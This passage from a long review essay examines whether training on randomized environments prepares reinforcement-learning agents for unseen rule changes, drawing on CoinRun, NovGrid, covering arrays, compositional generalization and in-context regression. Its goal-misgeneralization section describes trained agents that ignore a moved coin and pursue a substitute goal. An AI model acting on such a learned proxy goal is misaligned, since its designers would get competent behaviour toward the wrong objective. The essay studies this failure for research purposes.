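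The failures that Nugent and Deng found were most likely also unusual combinations. Each parameter value was within the trained range. If a failure had depended on one parameter being in the top 1% of its range, a million random images would have included about 10,000 examples. Failures as rare as the ones they found probably require particular values of several parameters at once. A combination that needs each of six parameters to fall in a particular tenth of its range appears in about one draw in a million. An agent may train on every value of every parameter and still almost never see such a combination.

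A separate problem arises when designers leave a combination of values out of training, as with the blue key and the north door in the grid world. None of the studies above tested this, since they all drew their parameters independently or from the same program for training and testing. Their results are evidence that an agent can fill small gaps between training examples, but not that it can combine two values it has only seen separately.

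Rules made of separate yes-or-no entries show most clearly how different such a combination can be. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update together at every step. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so the rule is a table of eight binary entries. An agent trained on many of these tables, with others withheld, will usually have seen both possible values of each entry. Under the grades used here, a withheld table is therefore a new combination rather than a new axis, even though it may look like an entirely new law of motion.

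Changing one entry in the table can transform the row's behaviour. In the standard numbering, rules 108 and 110 differ only in what happens to a 0 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right. Under rule 108, a random row soon settles into still or briefly repeating patterns. Under rule 110, it keeps producing structures that travel and collide, and these can carry out any computation. A small change in a pole's length usually has a small effect on how to balance it. An agent can use this to deal with lengths it has not seen, but it can't do the same with a table of binary entries. Success with new combinations of masses and lengths is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle new combinations of discrete rules, such as those in the grid world.

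### Beyond the range

Packer and colleagues' extrapolation scores are lower than their interpolation scores in most tasks, but this does not by itself show how well the randomized agents did, because they report only the combined score for each task, not its three factors. For example, PPO agents trained on the fixed version of Pendulum failed on it in every run. If they also failed on the random or extreme version, the extrapolation score would be zero no matter how well the randomized agents did.

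The extrapolation score, which combines three success rates, sets a minimum for S_RE, the randomized agents' success rate in extreme episodes. The other two rates cannot exceed 100%, so S_RE is at least the cube of the extrapolation score, with both written as fractions. A2C's extrapolation score in CartPole was 93.6%, so its randomized agents succeeded in at least 82% of extreme episodes. The same calculation gives at least 74% for A2C in Pendulum and at least 64% for PPO in CartPole. In these tasks, then, agents trained on a range of settings succeeded in most episodes with settings outside that range.

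A low score is weak evidence of how well or badly randomized agents handle new settings. For example, PPO's 10% in Hopper would result if randomized agents succeeded in 40% of extreme episodes, as they did inside the range, while agents from the fixed version succeeded in 14% of random episodes and 2% of extreme ones. It would also result if the randomized agents nearly always failed. EPOpt's higher average on extrapolation, 59.3% against PPO's 48.4%, is just as hard to interpret. Most of the difference comes from Pendulum, where PPO scored zero, and EPOpt did worse in CartPole. A2C without EPOpt averaged higher than both, at 63.7%.

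Values beyond the training range are not always harder. In MountainCar, PPO scored 90% on extrapolation and 84% on interpolation. Packer and colleagues found that the extreme version contained many cars with a strong enough push to reach the top easily. In most tasks, they chose the ranges by hand so that a PPO agent trained on the fixed version would struggle at the corners of the random range and fail completely at the outermost corners of the extreme one. The results therefore depend on how far and in which direction the researchers extended the ranges.

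Videos of HalfCheetah suggest one way that training on a range of settings can help outside that range. Agents trained on the fixed version ran with a level body, while those trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward. The forward-leaning agents could recover after falling on their faces and keep their balance after violent leaps, probably caused by unexpectedly high motor power. In the more extreme settings, agents also took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but less likely to fall. These habits do not depend on the exact value of any parameter, so they could still help when a value falls outside the trained range.

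Results from video games are less encouraging. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on levels of one difficulty and tested them on levels of another, and Cobbe and colleagues report that these agents regularly overfitted to their training levels. The evidence on extrapolation is therefore mixed even for ordered axes such as mass, friction and difficulty, and none of these experiments tested extrapolation on an unordered axis such as key colour.

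## What happens when a rule changes that the generator never varied?

The tests so far changed only features that the generator had varied in training. When researchers change a feature that training held fixed, agents can fail even after training on an enormous variety of levels. The clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, the video game in which Cobbe and colleagues measured how many levels an agent needs.

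### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels. The terrain, obstacles and enemies varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training.

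The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but earns little reward, because it acts as if it had a different goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

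During training, going to the coin and going right earned the same return on every level, much as the one-try and retrying policies tied in the grid world. The agents learned to go right, which fails when the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to recognise than the real one or that bring reward more often. To find out which substitute these agents had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

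Success rates on this test are easy to misread because an agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 56%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin's position is part of the level's layout, and moving the coin shows which goal the agent learned. The experiment is direct evidence about changes to features the generator never varied. Because the game's physics stayed the same, it is only indirect evidence about changes to what actions do.

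When Langosco and colleagues added the missing variation by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and it fell further as they raised that share. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then collect coins anywhere in the level, which agents trained with a fixed coin had failed to do.

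Such a small range is not always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. As the researchers enlarged the region, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Sometimes training does not determine what the right behaviour would be. In another maze, agents were trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a failure if the designers wanted lines, but in every training level the yellow object had also been the line.

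A game with keys and chests comes closer to the grid world used here. Agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. The same habit would help if a door suddenly needed two keys. Whether a learned habit helps or harms therefore depends on which of the features that training never varied changes.

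### Finding the rare levels that matter

If 2% of levels can be enough, designers might not need to know which levels matter, as long as training can find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare the informative levels can be. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent that does its best at the wrong goal can do badly at the right one, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle.

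Suppose that distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

$$\text{average loss} \le (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha$$

If α is 1%, the wrong goal lowers the agent's average return by at most 0.01. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it, so it can end with a policy that has the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε. Nugent and Deng found the same weakness of averages in computer vision.

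The alternative is to minimise the worst regret, or shortfall from the best achievable return. In the notation used earlier, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{c}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',c)-R(\pi,c)\Big]$$

How rarely the generator draws a level no longer matters, because the maximum is taken over the regret on every level in the set. In the basic theory, the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal on all of them and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero loses at most ε on any level in the set. Like the earlier guarantees, this one covers only levels in the set.

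Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid-world games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Agents trained by domain randomization pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game.

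The regret-based methods store levels on which the current agent has high regret and train it on those. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that are difficult. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best achievable return, learned it in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

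That exact calculation is rarely possible for harder tasks, because their designers seldom know the best achievable return. A more realistic version estimates that return from the highest one the agent has ever earned on the level. In keys and chests, agents seldom opened many chests by luck on the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated what was possible there and failed to select those levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomization.

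When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, there were none for selection to favor. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The method also needs a reward that remains correct on these unusual levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it does.

With this method, the designers of the grid world would not have to guess that a one-try policy might arise, or that two-key doors would expose it. If the generator produced a two-key door on one board in 100,000, a one-try policy would have high regret on that board, and the method could select such boards repeatedly. But someone would still have to write a program in which the number of keys can differ from one.

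### Maps from another generator

Navigation agents can be tested on structures that their own training generator cannot produce. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner to reach a goal on maps from four generators. The sparse generator scatters obstacles in open space, the maze generator builds right-angled corridors, and the graph generator makes passages that meet at irregular angles. The tile-based generator follows rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and its maps include warehouses, caverns and labyrinths.

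Four specialist policies each trained on one generator, and a fifth policy trained on all four. Each generator drew features such as map size and corridor width at random, so even the specialists trained with randomization. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test maps on which each policy reached the goal, averaged over three training runs.

| Training maps | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile-based | Mean |
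|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Graph | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tile-based | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The specialists averaged 91% on maps from their own generator and 64% on maps from the other three. The sparse specialist drove straight towards the goal and crashed in 97% of mazes. The maze specialist tended to overshoot the goal in the open and circle it until time ran out.

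The losses varied widely with the training maps. On the three generators each had not trained on, the sparse specialist averaged 34% and the tile-based specialist averaged 84%. This suggests that a more varied generator prepares an agent better for maps from other generators. But tile-based maps already contain narrow corridors and scattered obstacles, so the other generators' maps were partly familiar to that specialist.

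Mixing the generators produced the best average, with almost no loss in performance on any single type of map. But in simulation Jestel and colleagues tested the mixed policy only on the four generators it had trained on, so its 91.5% result applies to the trained range. They did not train a policy on three generators and test it on the fourth, which would have shown whether mixing helps with unfamiliar structures.

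The mixed policy also drove a real robot, which gives a little evidence from outside the four generators. In one run it crossed an arena with tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in training. On a real maze-like course it entered the same dead end twice and never reached the goal, although it had trained on mazes. A version with memory entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then reached the goal. As in CoinRun, these tests all changed the layout but not the effects of the robot's actions.

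### Agents trained under one set of rules

Other studies do change the rules, but their agents mostly trained under a single set of rules. These studies show how fragile an agent can be without randomization over rules, but not how well such randomization works.

NovGrid, the toolkit that supplies the two-key door, has ten other ready-made changes. Doors can lock or unlock, a forward command can move the agent two squares instead of one, and picking up an object can require two commands in a row. Carrying something can change what the agent's actions do, and actions that always worked can start to fail at random. Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. Barriers increase it, shortcuts reduce it, and "delta" changes leave it the same.

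They measured one delta change, on a 6 by 6 board with two keys and one door. A PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps with one key opening the door, and then the other key opened it instead. The agent's reward fell to about 0.05, compared with zero for a random agent. It recovered to 0.22 after learning from a single episode, but took about 300,000 steps to level off at 0.8, below its earlier reward.

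Balloch later compared PPO with two methods that learn a model of the environment. DreamerV2 learns a neural network model and trains its policy entirely on episodes the model predicts. WorldCloner, Balloch's own method, writes explicit rules, such as which key opens the door, and edits a rule when it predicts wrongly. The table gives the number of steps each method needed after the rule change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

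| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2.25 million | 0.53 million | 0.98 million |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 0.14 million | Never adapted | 0.08 million |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.08 million | 1.05 million | 1.07 million |

DreamerV2 failed to adapt when the lava became harmless, a change that made the task easier. Its old route around the lava still worked, so its reward did not drop. Its model kept predicting that lava was deadly, and the policy, trained only on those predictions, never went near the lava, so the agent never gathered the experience that would have corrected the model. The shortcut would have raised the reward only from about 0.97 to 0.99, but the failure shows that an agent can miss a rule change completely while performing as well as before.

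Balloch also tested PPO with ten methods that encourage exploration. After the key change, PPO alone took about 1.5 million steps to recover on average, and the fastest combination took just under 1 million. When Balloch doubled the thigh length of a simulated walking robot, PPO alone took 3.4 million steps and the fastest combination took 1.7 million. These averages exclude runs that never recovered. Better exploration shortened the period of poor performance, but a long one remained.

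We can't tell from this how an agent trained with randomization would have done. An agent that had always opened the door with the yellow key had no reason to try the blue one, but an agent trained with both might have tried it at once. Balloch and colleagues similarly expect that moving the goal would only slightly hurt the performance of an agent trained on randomized boards.

The same caution applies to a large study of Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained only on the original games on altered versions, most of them designed to be easier. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. A player who watches the ball should be unaffected, but many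 agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it.

On 15 games with one altered version each, every type of agent that learned from the screen image lost much of its score on most games. Even the most robust type, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half its score in 10 games. About 130 people played the same versions, and on average they improved in 13 games and got worse in two. Agents that received a list of objects instead of the image handled changed colours well, but still performed much worse after most gameplay changes.

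These figures probably exaggerate how often such agents fail. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 versions partly because most agents did worse on them, so they are not a fair sample of possible changes. The comparison with people is also uneven, since each person could learn while playing the altered game for 15 minutes, but the agents' weights stayed fixed. The study does show that an agent can play a game at or above human level and still depend on a detail that a simpler version removes.

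Training in a single setting does not always produce such fragile behaviour. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes robot agents, built on general-purpose AI models, that practised only in tidy scenes. They kept over 95% of their success when the researchers randomized the scenes, while a comparison policy, π0.5, lost between 19 and 32 percentage points in every category of task. The researchers attribute this to the agents learning more about what the task means than about how the scene looks. The test changed the scenes, not the rules, but it suggests that fragility depends on the learner as well as on the variety of its training.

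### The missing experiment

To test whether randomizing some rules prepares an agent for changes in others, researchers would have to vary many rules in training and then change one they had kept fixed. Very few studies do this. The CoinRun and navigation specialist experiments varied the training environments and then changed something that had stayed fixed, but it was an aspect of the layout. The experiments with keys, lava and Atari games did change rules, but the agents had trained without variation in those rules. For physics, the closest case is OpenAI's robot hand, which trained under many randomized conditions and then faced disturbances that its simulator did not model.

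Studies of randomized physics more often test the features they varied. *GzDRL* (2026), for example, trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pole while varying its mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10%. Across 1,000 test episodes with randomized dynamics, the resulting policy earned an average reward of 643, against 440 for one trained with fixed values. This gain doesn't show whether the policy could handle a change in a feature left out of the randomization, such as wind. Designers have begun to use the same method for language-model agents that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) adds noisy text, temporary software errors and irrelevant tools to the training examples, but these too are variations that designers chose.

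NovGrid's eleven changes would be enough for a proper test. Researchers could vary ten of them in training, keep the number of keys at one, and then test the agent on two-key doors. They would need two other agents for comparison, one trained with all eleven features fixed and one trained with all eleven varied, each for the same number of steps. If S is the percentage of two-key boards that an agent solves, the benefit of varying the other rules is

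$$\text{Share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{ten varied}} - S_{\text{all fixed}}}{S_{\text{all varied}} - S_{\text{all fixed}}}$$

Suppose an agent trained on fixed rules solved 5% of two-key boards, an agent trained with ten rules varied solved 35%, and an agent trained with all eleven varied, including the number of keys, solved 95%. Varying the other ten rules would then have produced a gain of 30 percentage points, one third of the 90-point gain from varying all eleven.

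One such result could be luck, because a habit learned under another rule might happen to work on two-key doors. The researchers would have to repeat the test with each of the eleven rules left out in turn. They should also train agents with two, five and eight varied rules. If the share recovered rose steadily with the number of varied rules, wide randomization would be preparing agents for rules outside the generator, and designers could expect further gains from varying more rules. If the share stayed near zero, designers would have to vary every rule whose changes they wanted agents to handle.

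An agent without memory cannot tell that it has already tried a key, so the test should include agents with and without memory. Researchers should record whether an agent gets stuck or competently does the wrong thing, as Langosco and colleagues did. Someone who did not design the training should choose which rule to leave out, as in the SAIL-ON programme.

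## How many rule sets are there, and must training sample them all?

If designers varied all eleven of NovGrid's rules in training, no single change would be new to the agent, but a combination of changes could be. With only two settings per rule, there would be 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. The third premise of the case against rule variants is that the number of combinations soon grows far beyond what training can sample.

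With k axes that take v values each, the number of rule sets is

$$N = v^k$$

Ten axes with three values each give 59,049 rule sets, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A small change in the form of a rule can also raise the count. The eight-entry tables described earlier for cellular automata allow 2⁸ = 256 rules. If a cell's next value depends on five cells instead of three, the table has 2⁵ = 32 entries, which allow 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion.

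For comparison, the CoinRun agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about 2 million. That many random draws would include each of the 59,049 rule sets about 34 times on average, but would cover less than 0.05% of the five-cell automata. So the premise holds except for small generators. It counts against training over variants only if an agent must train on a rule set to handle it.

### Covering every pair

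Software testers have the same problem. A device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each has 10²⁰ possible configurations, and a tester may have time for a few hundred. One solution is a covering array, which is a table with one row per test and one column per input. For any t inputs, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019, *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*).

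For example, three yes-or-no inputs have eight configurations, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include all four pairs of values for any two inputs. Four tests are enough because each covers three pairs at once, one for each way of choosing two inputs.

The saving grows with the number of inputs. For ten inputs with three values each, Kokkala and colleagues list 14 as the smallest number of tests that covers all pairs. For larger combinations, the table below uses arrays that Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues built for 11 or 12 inputs in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (2010). Deleting the extra columns leaves an array for ten inputs.

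| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 405 | 14 |
| Every combination of three values | 3,240 | At most 45 |
| Every combination of four values | 17,010 | At most 183 |
| Every full configuration | 59,049 | 59,049 |

For a fixed t, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Mathematicians know the exact minimum for pairs of yes-or-no inputs, where 10 tests are enough for 126 inputs and 20 are enough for 92,378. Domain randomization provides much of this benefit without constructing an array. If a generator chooses values uniformly for ten three-valued axes, there is more than a 99% chance that 100 random rule sets include every pair of values, and that 1,200 include every combination of four.

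This helps only if failures depend on a few factors at a time. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared records of real software faults to find how many conditions were needed to trigger each one. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to determine this. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface.

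Kuhn and colleagues conclude that testing all combinations of four to six values could be nearly as good as testing everything. NIST's *Our Research Program*, a page from the US standards agency where Kuhn works, reports the same limit of six interacting variables across thousands of failure reports. But covering larger combinations takes many tests when each input has many values. For the device with 20 inputs, covering all combinations of four values takes at least 10,000 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice. Combinations of six would take at least a million. The hidden failures that Nugent and Deng found in vision networks probably depended on these larger combinations.

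These results may not carry over to agents. Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's episode is a long sequence. An array also contains only the values that someone put into it. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of the Ariane 4, which made a numerical conversion in the software fail. A single condition triggered this failure, but no combination of Ariane 4 velocities would have revealed it.

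The third reason is that a test only has to expose a fault in a finished program, whereas an agent has to learn from its training environments. Even if those environments contain every small combination, the agent may not learn the right lesson from them. A covering array of eight rules includes every pair of entries in the table of a five-cell automaton, but it is hard to see how an agent could learn from those eight to handle the other 4.3 billion. Similarly, agents trained on only 100 CoinRun levels largely memorised them.

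### Rules built from shared parts

An agent can learn more easily from a short list of rule sets if the sets are built from parts that keep their meaning in every combination. An agent that has learned what lava does and what keys do might cope with the first board it sees that has both. Researchers call this compositional generalization.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, worked out what training must include for this to succeed. In their set-up, a "teacher" network has M modules, each of which is a set of network weights Θ. A task z mixes a few modules to give the weights that turn inputs into outputs:

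$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\,\Theta_m$$

A "student" network with the same structure is given the inputs and outputs from each training task, but not z. It has to learn its own modules that reproduce the outputs for every task.

They give an example with six modules, where each task mixes two. Suppose training covers the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has then trained on every module, but it can still fail on a task that mixes 1 and 6. A network can arrange its internal units in any order without changing its output. The student must use the same order for modules 1 to 3, because training adds 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and it must likewise use one order for modules 4 to 6. Nothing in training makes the two orders match, so adding module 1 to module 6 can combine units that don't correspond. If training also includes the pair 3 and 4, all six modules must share one order,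 and the student can mix them in any way.

Schug and colleagues prove that, under three main conditions, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will generalize to every mixture of modules. Every module must appear in training. The training tasks must connect the modules, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest. The student must also be no larger than the teacher, since a student with a spare module for each task could memorize the tasks.

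When these conditions hold, the number of training tasks only has to grow in proportion to the number of modules. In the example, 15 tasks are enough, three for each of the five pairs. With 100 modules, a chain of 99 pairs would need 297 tasks. But the proof assumes unlimited data for each task and does not show that ordinary training will find the perfect fit.

Schug and colleagues also ran experiments with limited data, including two in grid worlds. In one, an agent earned rewards for collecting coloured objects. Each task added together up to three of eight preference modules, which set the value of each colour, and the network had to infer the preferences from examples of optimal behaviour. In the other, a goal combined a maze, a target object, an action to perform on it and a quadrant of the board. Networks with a modular design did better than two standard designs on combinations withheld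 from training, but their advantage depended on the training set. Errors rose when training left out a preference module or split the modules into separate clusters, and accuracy fell when it left out one of the quadrants.

The networks did worse when a task combined more modules than any training task had, even though they had learned every module. So the number of rules in force at once can matter in its own right, and a designer who varies each rule may still forget to vary how many apply together.

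A modular design may not be necessary. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain feedforward networks on similar tasks and told each network which modules were active. Networks generalized better to withheld combinations of modules when they were larger or trained on more tasks. As the task families grew, the number of training tasks needed for good generalization rose more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² on withheld tasks was between 0.95 and 1, where 1 means perfect prediction. This held whether the researchers described the task in words, as a scrambled code or through examples of its inputs and outputs.

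Redhardt and colleagues explain this result by comparing two ways of solving the tasks. A network that memorises every combination needs a number of units that grows exponentially. They prove that a network that represents the modules separately can solve the tasks with a number of units proportional to M, but the proof doesn't show that training will find this solution.

Their plain networks failed under much the same conditions as the modular ones. Performance on withheld combinations fell when training left out a module, separated the modules into unconnected groups, or included a few modules only rarely. Making a few modules unusually common did no harm. These results suggest that a generator that puts a two-key door on one board in 100,000 may show it too rarely for an agent to learn to combine that rule with others.

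The amount of variety also matters more than the fraction of combinations that training covers. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Training always used a third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns (180 commands), the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not practised. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns (48 commands), it succeeded on 29%. The robot practised each verb with about ten combinations of adjective and noun in the larger set and about four in the smaller one. A larger set of possible rules can therefore make generalization easier, even though there are more rules to cover.

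All of these experiments used tasks built from known parts. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the parts of real-world data are usually unknown, so nobody can check whether training covers and connects them. They also mostly studied tasks that the network's input specified completely, whereas after an unannounced rule change an agent has to work out which rules apply.

### Learning a procedure instead of a list

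An agent can sometimes work out a rule it has never seen. The 4.3 billion five-cell automata differ only in the 32 entries of their tables, and an observer can read each entry the first time its pattern updates. A random row of 300 cells will usually contain all 32 patterns, so someone who watches it update once can write down the rule. An agent that can do this does not need to have met the rule in training, though knowing the rule does not tell it how to act well under it. Whether trained networks learn such a general procedure or only learn to recognise the rules they trained on depends on how varied those rules are.

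*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how much variety this takes. The experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and a simple kind of rule. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The network receives up to 16 examples, each made of eight input numbers x and an answer y, which is the weighted sum w · x plus random noise. It must predict each answer from the examples before it, with its parameters fixed, as in the in-context adaptation described earlier.

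There are two natural ways to do this. A network could assume that the current task is one of its training tasks, and average their weights according to how well each explains the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}} = \sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training task, the sum over j runs over the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights directly from the examples and needs no list:

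$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The list method is the best possible on the training tasks, and ridge regression is the best possible on new tasks drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the list method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵), training on more examples of each task eventually made the transformers more like the list method. Above it, more examples made them more like ridge regression. Earlier sections showed that training can select among policies that tie on the objective, but here it led to a general method that scored slightly worse on the objective than the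 list method.

The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complex. Doubling the number of weights about doubled the number of tasks needed, from roughly 2¹⁴ for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. The threshold also depends on the network, and a smaller transformer reached it between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. These are still large numbers for such a simple rule, and the test used only new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

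In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) went beyond that range. They used ten weights and treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space, or a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap extending a chosen angle from one pole, so a 180° cap covers the whole sphere. They trained 12 networks with caps from 15° to 180° and tested each on narrow bands all over the sphere, with 50 examples per task.

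When the cap was smaller than about 120°, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. From about 120° upwards, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. This threshold stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the number of weights or layers in the network, but it was about 135° with noisy answers. Networks trained on too few tasks failed even inside a wide cap.

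This transfer is less dramatic than the angles suggest, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. A 120° cap contains about 94% of the surface and a 135° cap about 99%, so full transfer required training on nearly the whole space. But networks trained on a 45° cap, which contains less than 1% of the surface, already did better on distant tasks than a method that picks the closest task inside the cap. An ideal Bayesian learner that gave every task outside the cap zero probability could do no better than that closest task. The theory of Ghosh and colleagues has the same limit, but trained networks do not follow such a prior exactly and can sometimes generalize beyond it.

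### Directions that training never used

Even the smallest of these caps contains tasks that use all ten inputs, so every input affects the answer, if only slightly, in the training data. The results change when an input never affects the answer during training.

Suppose there are three inputs. In some training tasks the answer depends only on the first, in others only on the second, and never on the third. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that, given enough examples in each prompt, such training can prepare a simplified transformer for tasks that mix the first two inputs, even though no training task combined them. For example, the answer might be 0.6 times the first input plus 0.8 times the second. This new task lies in the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all tasks that can be made by scaling the training tasks and adding them together.

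A task that depends on the third input lies outside the span. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) concludes that, in its setting, networks can generalize to new kinds of task only inside the span. Goddard and colleagues describe a similar experiment by other researchers, in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. Razin and colleagues' linear controllers had the same weakness in directions that training never reached.

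The same limit appears with more varied functions. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer on kinds of mathematical function it had not seen in training. It behaved as if it were picking a function of a kind it already knew and adjusting it to fit the new examples. This can give a tolerable approximation if the new function resembles a familiar one, but the transformer does not learn the new kind of function.

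In the grid world, the number of keys a door needs is like the third input. If designers add it to the generator, they may not have to show the agent a two-key door with every key colour, door position and lava layout, because a well-connected sample of combinations may be enough. The huge number of combinations is therefore a weaker objection to training over variants than the third premise suggests. But all 24 original boards have doors that need one key, and no selection or recombination of them will produce a door that needs two.

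## Can randomization prepare an agent for changes nobody listed?

A designer who never thought of two-key doors might still prepare an agent for them. One way is to train the agent under disturbances that resemble the effects of many different causes. Another is to give the policy a memory, so that it can work out during an episode what its actions now do. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, because roboticists know that their simulators are wrong without knowing exactly how.

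### Ranges that widen by themselves

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-fingered hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation. Its easier task is to turn a plain block to one target orientation after another, and its harder task is to carry out the moves that solve a scrambled Rubik's cube. Ordinary software works out the moves, so the policy only has to flip the cube and rotate its top face without dropping it.

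In earlier work on the block, the OpenAI team had set the randomization ranges by hand and adjusted them after trials on the robot. Automatic domain randomization does this adjusting during training:

1. Training starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot, so the lower and upper limits of every feature are equal.
2. In half of the runs, the algorithm picks one feature at random and sets it to its lower or upper limit. It draws all the other features from their current ranges.
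3. The algorithm counts the targets that the policy reaches in each of these runs. Once it has 240 results for a limit, it takes their average.
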